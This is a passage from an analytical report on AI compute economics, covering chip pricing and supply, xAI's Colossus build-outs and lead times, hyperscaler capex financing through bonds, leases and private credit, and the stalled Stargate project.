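| First quarter of 2025 | 1.9× | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.8× |

In the first year, nearly all the growth in computing power came from higher spending. Buyers spent six times as much and got six times the computing power, so supply must have expanded almost as fast as budgets. By 2025, better chips contributed slightly more to the growth than higher spending did.

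The first row also reflects unusually slow improvement in computing power per dollar. It usually grows about 1.4-fold a year, so it should have risen by about two thirds from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024. It rose by only about 9 percent, which left computing roughly 50 percent more expensive than it would have been on the usual trend. For example, the H100 was 3.2 times as fast as the A100, Nvidia's previous leading chip, but cost 2.5 times as much, so buyers gained only 27 percent per dollar and Nvidia and its suppliers took the rest of the improvement.

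Demand can't be assumed to explain all of this. Performance per dollar normally rises in steps, when a new generation of chips takes over, so a flat year and a half between two generations could have happened without ChatGPT. The later move to Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up for the flat period.

Nvidia's accounts suggest a smaller effect. Its revenue from data-center computing chips rose roughly ninefold in two years, from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, according to Epoch AI. By then, net profit was 56 percent of the company's sales. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, rose from 65 percent in fiscal 2022, before the boom, to 75 percent in fiscal 2025. A product that costs $1 to make sells for $2.86 at the first margin and $4 at the second. If those company-wide margins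 are typical of its AI chips, Nvidia raised its prices by about 40 percent relative to its costs, and most of the extra money buyers spent went toward more chips.

Google avoids much of this markup because it designs its own TPUs and pays other companies to make them. In late 2025, one recent TPU provided about 2.5 times as much rated computing speed per dollar as Nvidia's best-selling chip. The comparison favors Google because it leaves out any margin Google would charge an outside customer, but it shows that a chip's price depends heavily on who is buying.

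Price increases became more visible in 2026. Epoch AI found that memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit, had been the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Microsoft said that higher memory prices had added $25 billion to its 2026 budget, about a seventh of the $170 billion it now expects to spend. The extra $25 billion buys no additional computing power.

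Hourly chip rental prices also rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. After that rise, a laboratory that tripled its rental budget would have got 2.3 times as many chips. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for a data center equivalent to about 300,000 H100s and part of a second one. If the first site accounts for most of that sum, Anthropic is paying more for a year's use than new chips with the same computing power would cost. It probably agreed to this because of how long it would have waited for new ones.

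Even so, supply kept growing. Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023 and 550,000 chips of the same family a year later, while the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer chips are faster, the total computing power shipped doubled. Shipments can apparently grow this fast when a supplier has a new product and has already booked factory space.

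Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write, seemed to be rising much faster than the capacity to produce them. That would explain how prices could rise while output more than doubled every year. Over the whole period, the higher spending mostly bought more computing power. Hyperscaler capex has grown 1.7-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give annual growth of 2.5-fold, the rate at which chip sales have grown since 2024.

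### Would the trend have broken without it?

So far, the investment wave does not appear to have caused a jump in training compute. The compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year before ChatGPT and at about that rate or a little less afterward. The new spending may instead have kept the trend going. Fivefold annual growth cannot continue for long on a fixed supply of chips, so without the investment it might soon have slowed.

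A simple calculation helps to separate the effect of higher spending from that of better chips. If buyers had kept spending on AI chips at the early 2023 rate, about $3.8 billion a quarter in 2025 dollars, and chips had improved as they did, buyers would have bought about 2.3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. On the same data, they actually bought about 22 million. OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million by then.

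If spending had stayed flat, a company could still have trained Grok 4 in 2025, but the run would have taken between 4 and 9 percent of all the AI chips sold since the start of 2023, instead of about 1 percent. That would have been expensive, but a rich and determined developer could have afforded it. If spending had stayed flat through 2026 as well, the world would have bought about 4 million H100-equivalents since 2023. A 100-day run on the fivefold trend in December 2026 would have needed between a fifth and three fifths of them, depending on when the trend is taken to start and which arithmetic the developer used. No laboratory could plausibly have obtained that many while others were serving hundreds of millions of users.

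The largest runs up to 2025 therefore probably didn't need the investment wave, but the largest runs since some time in 2026 have needed it. This calculation is crude. Without the wave, lower demand would have made chips cheaper, and the trend might have lasted a little longer. But Nvidia and its suppliers would also have had less revenue and might have developed Blackwell more slowly, which would have ended the trend sooner. The early reasoning models would also have given developers some way to improve their models without larger runs.

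The size of the jump depends on the baseline, as it did for the Great Eastern. By the end of 2025, the world had almost ten times as many H100-equivalents as it would have had with flat spending. Better chips alone would have taken between five and six years to produce that gain. Measured against the fivefold trend in the largest training runs, the spending produced no lead.

Investment may soon grow too slowly to sustain the trend in training compute. Computing power at the leading laboratories has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world as a whole, so their share has been rising. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and continued at those rates, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the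 whole industry. Longer training runs could not add much either, because they are already close to the nine-month limit.

Fourfold growth would then require the world's spending on AI to more than double every year, even with better chips. Spending would have to rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029, or about an eighth of the present US economy. If it grew at the hyperscalers' recent rate of 70 percent a year, it would reach $2.9 trillion in 2029.

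## xAI's Colossus: how quickly money becomes a working cluster

The investment wave's chips went to many buyers and uses, but Elon Musk's company xAI put most of its money into one site. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in February 2025 it released the largest model then in the public records. Its history shows roughly how fast a well-funded newcomer can turn money into training compute.

### Four months to fill a factory

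xAI raised $6 billion from investors in May 2024. It had tried to get computing power for its next model, Grok 3, from the cloud company Oracle, but decided that buying its own chips would be faster. It chose a site in Memphis, Tennessee, only in June, according to Fortune (2024). At the beginning of September, Musk announced that a cluster of 100,000 H100s called Colossus was running there, 122 days after work started. Counting back 122 days leads to the first days of May, so the work must have begun before xAI announced either the site or the funding.

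xAI did not have to construct a building. In SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for the stock market listing of Musk's rocket company, which bought xAI in February 2026, SpaceX explains that the cluster went into the shell of an existing factory. The chips needed about 130 megawatts. The site is close to a 1.1-gigawatt gas power station, as the supercomputing specialist Lockwood notes, and SpaceX credits its speed partly to generating electricity on site and storing it in batteries.

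Nvidia told customers that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. It began on only part of the cluster, and Epoch AI counts 25,000 working chips in mid-August. xAI didn't have to wait for a chip plant to expand, because its order was less than a fifth of the H100-family chips that Nvidia had sold in the first quarter of 2024.

The first cluster probably cost between $5 billion and $6 billion, nearly all the money xAI had just raised, assuming $26,000 to $30,000 per H100 and about as much again for servers and networking. xAI raised another $6 billion in December 2024 and had doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips by February. Epoch AI puts the hardware cost of this second phase at nearly $10 billion. That figure probably covers the whole enlarged cluster, because it is close to what 200,000 chips would cost on the same assumptions.

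With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, the original 100,000 chips would have needed about 135 days to train Grok 3. xAI released the model on February 17, 2025, about nine months after the funding round.

### A jump for xAI, but not for the frontier

GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok 3 about 4.6 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI. The two releases were 1.93 years apart. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 therefore predicts:

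2.1 × 10²⁵ × 5^1.93 ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Grok 3 was within 2 percent of the trend, but the estimates are too rough to support that precision. If the true trend was 4× a year, Grok 3 was at 1.5 times the trend, and if it was 6×, Grok 3 was about 30 percent below it.

Starting the trend from a different model changes the result little. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, used an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the most of any model before Grok 3. Extending the trend from there gives about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by February 2025, which puts Grok 3 two months ahead of the trend.

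For xAI itself, though, the jump was large. Its previous model, Grok 2, came out in August 2024 and used 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a seventh of the trend value at the time. Six months later, Grok 3 used 15 times as much, while the trend rose only 2.3 times. The excess equals about 1.2 years of growth at the trend rate. This brought xAI roughly up to the trend, but its growth then slowed. Grok 4 followed five months later with only about 10 percent more compute, while the trend nearly doubled. Epoch AI bases its Grok 4 estimate largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

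Colossus raised the record for a single site by only about a quarter, because Google's data center in Papillion, Nebraska, already had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024. OpenAI had more chips in total but needed them for customers and experiments, while xAI had far fewer users to serve and could give most of a cluster to one training run.

xAI's spending surge seems to have kept the public record for training compute on its trend at a time when the other leading laboratories had other uses for their chips. Without xAI, the record might have fallen well behind. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok 3, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about a seventh of Grok 3's total. This estimate is imprecise, and GPT-4.5 may have used considerably more.

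A newcomer can make this kind of leap by buying a modest share of what chipmakers already produce. But a company can raise the whole frontier above its trend only if it starts at the front and then builds much more than its rivals.

### Colossus 2

xAI tried to do that next. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite images and company statements to follow the growth of its second Memphis site, where workers began clearing land on February 28, 2025. The table adds the first Colossus for comparison.

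| Site and date | Time since work began | H100-equivalents | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, September 2024 | 4 months | 100,000 | $5–6 billion |
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | 8 months | 278,000 | $9.1 billion |
| Colossus 2, April 2026 | 13 months | 556,000 | $18.6 billion |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 15.5 months | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion |

SpaceX reports much shorter times. It says it brought the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 online in 91 days and the next 110,000 in 64, and compares this with an industry benchmark of two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. But satellite images from September 2025, more than six months after land clearing began, show power turbines not yet fully connected. The 91 days must therefore exclude much of the preparation, while the two-year benchmark is for a site built from nothing.

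Musk has also announced milestones before construction reached them. In January 2026 he claimed that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, but Epoch AI could find cooling for only about 350 megawatts, the technology site 3DTested reported. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt of total power, including cooling, between April and June.

In late 2026, Colossus 2 is either the largest or second-largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists 946 megawatts of computing equipment at Colossus 2 and 1,037 at Amazon's New Carlisle site. Another Epoch AI page ranks Colossus 2 first, with 1,246 megawatts, about a third more than the other figure. The higher figure fits the estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's November dashboard, which is also about a third above the June number. Epoch AI expects about one in five of its power estimates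 to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the ranking is uncertain.

The spending is still rising. SpaceX's AI division had capital expenditure of $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX has 3.6 gigawatts under construction across several sites and expects to build about 13 gigawatts in 2027. They think this is possible and have identified more than 9 of the 13 gigawatts. Given the January announcement, the capacity under construction is the safer figure to rely on.

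So far the larger site has not produced a larger known training run. SpaceX was training Grok 5 there by May 2026, but the capacity it rents to Anthropic includes part of the same site. Either company can end that deal with 90 days' notice, according to the part of the filing that Willison (2026) quotes. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), reports that xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter and had not done so by early December. In November Musk conceded that the latest Grok was weaker than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. xAI had the most powerful single data center within about four months of its $6 billion funding round, and again about two years after the round, but it has not produced the best model.

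### The ladder of lead times

Lead time is the time from committing money to having the computing power in use. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that it grows by about a year with every tenfold rise in a developer's investment, because each larger scale requires something slower to obtain:

| What the developer needs | Total investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
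| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The investment column gives the amount a developer is spending on computing hardware when each need arises, not the cost of meeting that need. For example, a $300 billion order could require new chip plants because it could take tens or hundreds of millions of chips, more than existing plants could make. The lead time rises by four to five years as investment grows from $30 million to $300 billion, or four tenfold steps, which gives the rule of a year per step.

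Longer lead times slow growth because investors prefer to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next. In mid-2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates that lead times would delay this until about 2035. This argument applies to a developer's whole stock of chips, so training runs could keep growing fivefold annually for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share.

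### Can builders shorten the wait?

Colossus is a counterexample that Epoch AI discusses. The ladder implies that a cluster of that cost takes at least a year to build, but xAI finished Colossus in four months. xAI skipped two of the slowest steps because it had an existing building and nearby power, and few sites offer both. But xAI was fast again at Colossus 2, a $36 billion site that it built in 15.5 months instead of the expected two or three years.

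The two sites fit the other half of Epoch AI's argument surprisingly well. Colossus 2 had 11 times the computing power of the first cluster and took 11.5 months longer, so xAI's lead time grew by about 11 months for a tenfold increase. Two projects are limited evidence, and their lead times may not have been measured from the same stage. Still, xAI seems to have cut roughly a year from the lead time at each scale without changing how fast lead time rises with computing power. Epoch AI considers a smaller rise of four months per tenfold increase plausible, but the two Memphis sites do not support it.

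Builders can also do more of the work in parallel, so that a project takes only as long as its slowest part. Getting electricity is often the slowest part. xAI installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, and ran Colossus 2 largely on them. *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Musk announced a large connection to the regional grid only on November 29, 2026. By then, 21 months had passed since the land clearing and more than five months since the site had reached 946 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was also planned to run on gas generators first and connect to the grid later. This shortcut has led to fights over permits and pollution from dozens of temporary turbines, which Gaffney describes in *The data center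 backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

Parallel work may be shortening other projects too. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but now expects that in 2028. Some steps still have to happen in order, because companies use the first buildings on a site to find mistakes before they repeat the design.

A developer can seek permits before it has the money to build. This could save a lot of time where reviews are slow, since federal environmental reviews in the United States took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. But a backer who decides suddenly won't have permits in hand, and would have to buy a site that someone else had prepared, as xAI did with its factory.

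Government backing could shorten the wait further. A state could waive permits, speed up power projects and give one developer first claim on chips and electrical equipment, much as the War Production Board's priority ratings did for the Manhattan Project. That might bring an ordinary builder close to xAI's speed. It would help less with expanding chip production, since ASML's chipmaking machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a plant then needs time to install them and reduce its defects. Aircraft plants in the 1940s faced a similar wait despite strong government support.

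Completed projects now provide a check on the ladder. Epoch AI gives 2.1 years as the time to build a gigawatt site in November 2026. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) puts the typical cost of such a site at about $30 billion, for which the ladder predicts two to three years. The agreement is good but slightly misleading, because Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction. The time from committing the money is longer if the backer still has to find land, obtain permits and arrange power.

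Frontier training compute keeps growing while a cluster is being built. The trend, which grows fivefold a year, rose by a factor of 1.7 in the four months xAI took to build its first cluster. It rises 29-fold in the 2.1 years needed to build a gigawatt site, so a backer who starts one today must plan a training run 29 times the current trend value just to match the trend when the site is ready.

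## Big technology companies' turn to borrowing, 2025 to 2026

xAI paid for its first cluster with the money from a single funding round. The five hyperscalers spend more than a hundred times as much every year, and until recently their own businesses earned enough to cover it. In 2026 their capex outgrew those earnings, so further growth depends on how much lenders and shareholders will supply.

### When capex overtook cash flow

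Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its running costs but before buying long-lived assets. Subtracting capex leaves free cash flow, which a company can save or pay out to its owners. In the table, operating cash flow comes from the companies' annual reports and 2025 capex from Wachter and Wachter. The last column compares the latest capex plans for 2026 with 2025 cash flow.

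| Company | Operating cash flow, 2025 | Capex, 2025 | Capex as a share of cash flow | 2026 plan as a share of 2025 cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $140 billion | $132 billion | 94% | about 160% |
| Alphabet | $165 billion | $91 billion | 55% | about 120% |
| Microsoft (year to June) | $136 billion | $65 billion | 48% | about 125% |
| Meta | $116 billion | $72 billion | 62% | about 120% |
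| Oracle (year to May) | $21 billion | $21 billion | 100% | about 310% |
| Total | about $580 billion | $381 billion | 66% | about 140% |

In 2025 Oracle spent all of its cash flow on capex and Amazon nearly all, while the other three had plenty left. For 2026, all five planned capex above their 2025 cash flow. Their combined cash flow would have to grow by almost 40 percent to cover the plans. If it grows by 15 to 20 percent, they will be $100 billion to $130 billion short. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) also projects that 2026 will be the first year in which their combined capex exceeds their cash flow.

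In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet spent half of its operating cash flow on capex. A year later, Rijo reports, capex had more than doubled to $51.4 billion and operating cash flow had fallen 13 percent to $42.3 billion, leaving a shortfall of $9.1 billion. The shortfall in the previous quarter was $5.9 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes, a kind of bond, and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back none of its own stock.

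Timing explains part of the shortfall. Inventory, unpaid customer bills, taxes and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash during the quarter. Without them, operating cash flow would have been nearly $60 billion, enough to pay for that quarter's capex but not for the spending Alphabet plans for the fourth quarter.

### Bonds, shares and leases

Corporate bonds have been the hyperscalers' main source of outside money, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The hyperscalers issued an average of $28 billion in bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, about $120 billion in 2025, and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* Most of the bonds issued in 2025 run for more than five years, so the companies can finish a building program before repaying the money.

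The hyperscalers could borrow this much because they had little debt to begin with. But as they issued more bonds, the price of insuring against their default rose, especially for companies with weaker credit ratings. Brown (2026) points out in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* that they also compete for savings with every other borrower, including the US government, which runs a deficit of about $2 trillion a year.

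A company that sells new shares has nothing to repay, but its existing shareholders then own a smaller part of it. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees doubted in *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026) that share sales would suit these projects, because AI share prices were volatile and companies could sell only at favorable moments. In June 2026 Alphabet announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

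Share sales have therefore raised more than the BIS economists expected, but the amount they raise depends on the share price. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64 percent the day after it reported its third-quarter shortfall, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Estimates during the day put the loss in market value at around $500 billion, about two and a half times Alphabet's planned capex for 2026. Investors were also reacting to slower growth in its search business.

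Under a lease, a developer borrows money to build the data center, and the hyperscaler pays rent. Lenders accept this because a company with a strong credit rating has promised the rent. Wachter and Wachter report that Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. The rating agency S&P counts about $675 billion of such leases across all five companies. The companies will have to pay these rents from the same future cash flow they need for capex.

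### Private credit and loans against chips

Private credit funds lend money from pension funds, insurers and other investors. They negotiate each loan directly with the borrower, which lets them take on construction risks that a bank might refuse. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that these funds had lent AI companies over $200 billion, almost 8 percent of the funds' outstanding loans, and projected that this lending would reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The funds manage about $2.2 trillion in total, less than three years of hyperscaler capex at the 2026 rate.

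Private credit lenders charge AI companies an average of 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. The lenders apparently regard AI companies as no safer than their average borrower, while shareholders have paid prices that reflect expectations of enormous profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either the lenders are underestimating the risk or the shareholders are overestimating the profits.

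Some lenders accept chips as security. Chicago Booth estimates that specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets. Faster chips displace older ones every two or three years, and nobody knows what a large stock of used ones would sell for. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created a company to borrow another $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, that company will sell the chips, and their manufacturer, Broadcom, has promised to make up any shortfall. But Broadcom would probably owe this money just when demand for its own products had collapsed.

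Nobody has a reliable total for the industry's debt. Chicago Booth's estimates for project loans, private credit, asset-backed securities and chip-backed loans add up to about $545 billion, in addition to $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds. 许's *史上最大投资潮* reports an interview in which Van Nieuwerburgh put off-balance-sheet structures alone at about $1.4 trillion, with banks holding roughly half. The two sources may define these structures differently. Without agreed figures, a lender cannot easily tell how much of its other business depends on the same few tenants.

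### The Hyperion deal

Meta's Hyperion data center is the best-documented example of a joint venture that keeps debt off a hyperscaler's balance sheet. According to the March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's study, Meta began as the sole owner, then sold 80 percent of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. The two companies own the site through a joint venture called Beignet.

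In October 2025 Beignet raised $27 billion by selling bonds to outside investors, the largest issue of investment-grade corporate debt in US history. Its assets are worth about $30 billion, so debt pays for about 90 percent of the project. The rating agency Standard & Poor's still rated the bonds only one notch below Meta's own, because repayment depends on Meta's rent.

Meta is the only tenant. It has agreed to five consecutive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049, when the bonds mature. At each renewal it can leave all or part of the site. The owners would then offer the vacated property for sale, and Meta would have to pay the difference if it sold for less than a guaranteed minimum.

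If Meta left in 2033, the guaranteed minimum was $25 billion, and a buyer paid $15 billion, Meta would owe $10 billion. Blue Owl and Meta, as the owners, would lose whatever part of their investment the guarantee did not cover. The bondholders would lose money only if the sale and Meta's payment together did not cover the debt, most likely because Meta was in financial trouble. Most of the risk therefore stays with Meta. But under American accounting rules, Meta records neither the future rents nor the guarantee as a liability, although it will have to pay one or the other.

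Meta pays for this arrangement through higher rent. Beignet's bonds yield 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, and the difference adds over $5 billion in interest over the bonds' life. In return, Meta reports less debt, which protects its credit rating and helps keep its shares valued like those of a software company rather than a builder.

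The $30 billion for Meta's Hyperion project probably pays for buildings and power rather than chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $2.6 billion for buildings and power and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. At the same rates, Hyperion's two gigawatts would need $26 billion for buildings and power, which is close to the project's $30 billion, and $56 billion for equipment, most of which Meta would have to find elsewhere. Lenders prefer buildings because they last for decades, while hyperscalers mostly buy the chips with their own money. When outside investors pay for the buildings, hyperscalers have more cash left for chips.

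### Larger than the railroads

Van Nieuwerburgh also estimates the cost of the entire US buildout. In his central scenario, developers bring 183 gigawatts of new capacity into use by 2032 and another 117 gigawatts later, and never finish a further 227 gigawatts. They spend $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. The table compares this with earlier booms, using figures from 许's article and EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

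| US investment boom | Average share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.63% |
| Railroads, 1870–1890 | 2.24% |
| Telecom and fiber, 1996–2003 | 1.10% |
| Interstate highways | about 1.1% |
| Canals | about 0.66% |
| Electrification | about 0.5% |

These figures are still changing. The March draft gave 2.8 percent for AI, 2.4 percent for railroads and 0.8 percent for telecom. A later version reduced the AI total to nearly $9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026).

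The comparison with railroads also favors AI. Van Nieuwerburgh has said that the railroad figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, while the AI figure includes computing equipment, which makes up about two thirds of a campus's cost. Without that equipment, AI's share would be about 1.2 percent of GDP, roughly half the railroads' share. The AI boom is clearly larger than the telecom boom, but whether it is larger than the railroad boom may depend on whether equipment is included.

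Aldasoro and colleagues considered the AI boom modest by historical standards, but they measured it in mid-2025, when it had added only about 1 percent of GDP to investment. The rise in American technology investment in the 1990s was twice as large. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom of the 2000s were each more than five times as large, relative to GDP. Private investors can evidently finance increases of that size, though the Japanese and Australian booms each took about seven years.

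### Why investors pay in stages

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking as much as $7 trillion for a worldwide expansion of chip plants, power and data centers. That sum was about a quarter of US GDP and almost 50 times what the five hyperscalers had invested in 2023. OpenAI's revenue was then around $2 billion a year. Later that year the New York Times reported that TSMC's executives had found the plan absurd, and that Altman was now talking about hundreds of billions of dollars.

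Just over two years later, Van Nieuwerburgh's central scenario exceeds $7 trillion for the United States alone. The timing was therefore a bigger obstacle than the total, because Altman wanted commitments before AI had earned much. Backers have since funded the expansion in stages, looking at the results of each one.

An example shows why they prefer this. Suppose a $1 trillion project has an even chance of being worth $2 trillion or only $200 billion. An investor who pays for everything at once gains $1 trillion or loses $800 billion, for an average gain of $100 billion. If the investor can instead build a tenth of the project first and continue only if it succeeds, the possible gain is still $1 trillion, but the possible loss falls to $80 billion and the average gain rises to $460 billion. Waiting for the result is therefore worth $360 billion, minus the cost of the delay. An investor who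 fears that a rival will take the whole market might still pay for everything at once.

Staged investment can still end in overbuilding. Li (2026), in *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?*, a Federal Reserve note, models investors who know that a technology is valuable but not how valuable. If the technology will eventually multiply productivity by *A*, the amount of capital that can make full use of it is:

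**useful capital = original capital × A^(1/(1−α))**

Here α measures how much output depends on capital. If α is one third, a typical value, a technology that doubles productivity can use 2.8 times the original capital. Until investors reach that level, output grows in proportion to capital whatever the value of *A*, so each success shows only that they haven't reached the limit yet. They find out where the limit is only after they have built too much.

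In Li's model, the stages can also get larger. Investment accelerates if each successful doubling of productivity lowers the chance that the next one will reach the limit. Investors then become more confident with every success and may overshoot by a wide margin, even though each decision was reasonable when they made it. In one of Li's calculations, the boom lasts nine years before they overshoot.

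Wachter and Wachter find that planned capex of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 is justified if the AI sector's productivity has risen about 2.7-fold. In their model, the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so companies invest heavily until they have about 2.7 times as much capital. After that, unless productivity jumped again, they would mainly need to replace old equipment. If this took 2.7 times the investment of 2022, it would cost about $420 billion a year, far below current plans.

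Wachter and Wachter infer the 2.7-fold gain from the companies' spending, not from what AI can do, by assuming that the companies have judged their investments correctly. They also treat all capex in 2022 as AI investment. If some of that money went to warehouses and offices, the gain would have to be larger.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that, to earn a 10 percent return, the US buildout would have to generate $3.7 trillion of revenue a year within six years, or about 9 percent of GDP. That is seven times Alphabet's current total revenue.

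### How far private money could go

Ten times the hyperscalers' 2026 capex would be about $8 trillion, a quarter of US GDP, so private investors cannot finance another tenfold rise soon. A rough estimate of what they could finance starts with the companies' operating cash flow, about $680 billion in 2026 and growing 20 percent a year. It assumes that the companies put all of this into AI and stop dividends, share buybacks and acquisitions. It also assumes that bond issues reach $500 billion in 2027, about twice the pace of early 2026, and that several companies sell shares on Alphabet's scale.

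| Source of money | Most in 2027 | Most in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $0.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Bonds | $0.5 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| New shares | $0.2 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| Leases, joint ventures and private credit | $0.3 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| Total | $1.8 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| Compared with 2026 | 2.0× | 3.1× |
| Share of US GDP | about 5.5% | about 8% |

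The 2026 base of $0.9 trillion is the companies' capex plus a guess of $100 billion for projects outside their accounts. The outside money in 2027 adds up to $1 trillion. For comparison, Morgan Stanley expects outside investors to supply about $400 billion a year from 2025 to 2028, somewhat more than half of the $2.9 trillion it projects for the period. West (2026) cites a similar projection in testimony to a Senate committee.

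Private finance could therefore roughly double the industry's spending in one year and triple it in three. With reasonable changes to the assumptions, spending could grow to between 1.5 and 2.5 times its current level in one year, and to between two and four times in three. The companies were already on course for about $1.1 trillion of capex in 2027, and the one-year maximum is only about 50 percent above that. Sovereign funds or government guarantees could raise these limits.

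A single company could increase its spending by more, because it could draw on money that would otherwise go to its rivals. If Alphabet attracted a third of the outside money available in 2027 and added its own cash flow, it could spend about $530 billion, or 2.7 times its 2026 capex. That increase would still be smaller than the 3.5-fold annual growth in the cost of frontier training runs.

Lenders and shareholders could stop the rise well before it reaches these limits. A company whose shares fall sharply must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and lenders may also demand more collateral. Chicago Booth estimates that if a severe fall cut the value of AI-related shares by $10 trillion to $14 trillion, lenders would lose only $60 billion to $140 billion. The financial system could probably absorb those losses, but it would be much harder to raise money for new projects.

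Disappointing revenue is the most likely cause of such a fall. New competition could also reduce what customers pay. In July 2026, a Chinese laboratory released a free model that came close to the leading American systems. Higher interest rates seem less of a threat, since Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the builders are so eager that recent increases won't deter them much. But he expects them to overbuild eventually, as property developers do in every cycle.

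The companies could not cut their spending quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet alone has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031. Builders would also finish many sites they had already paid for, so computing power would probably keep growing for a year or more after new funding stopped.

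## Stargate and the Gulf funds: state and sovereign money

Private lenders and shareholders could roughly double AI spending in one year, so a larger surge would need another source of money, most obviously states. The Stargate Project, which President Trump introduced at the White House on January 21, 2025, was a private company that planned to build data centers in the United States for OpenAI, though many people took it for a government program. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) put the investment at $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion "immediately", and promised no federal money. Of the four initial funders, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank were private, and only MGX, an investment company created by Abu Dhabi's government, brought state money.

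### What became of the $500 billion

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Announced, January 2025 | $500 billion over four years |
| Contracted | about $300 billion, at face value |
| Cost of the finished capacity, November 2026 | $23–31 billion |
| Computing equipment running, November 2026 | 0.6–0.8 gigawatts |

Stargate, the company that was supposed to spend the money, had not secured a single deal six months after the announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Asianet Newsable summarized, and Oracle's chief executive said that it had not yet formed. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* reports that after more than a year it still had no staff and was developing no data centers, because the partners disagreed over who was responsible for what.

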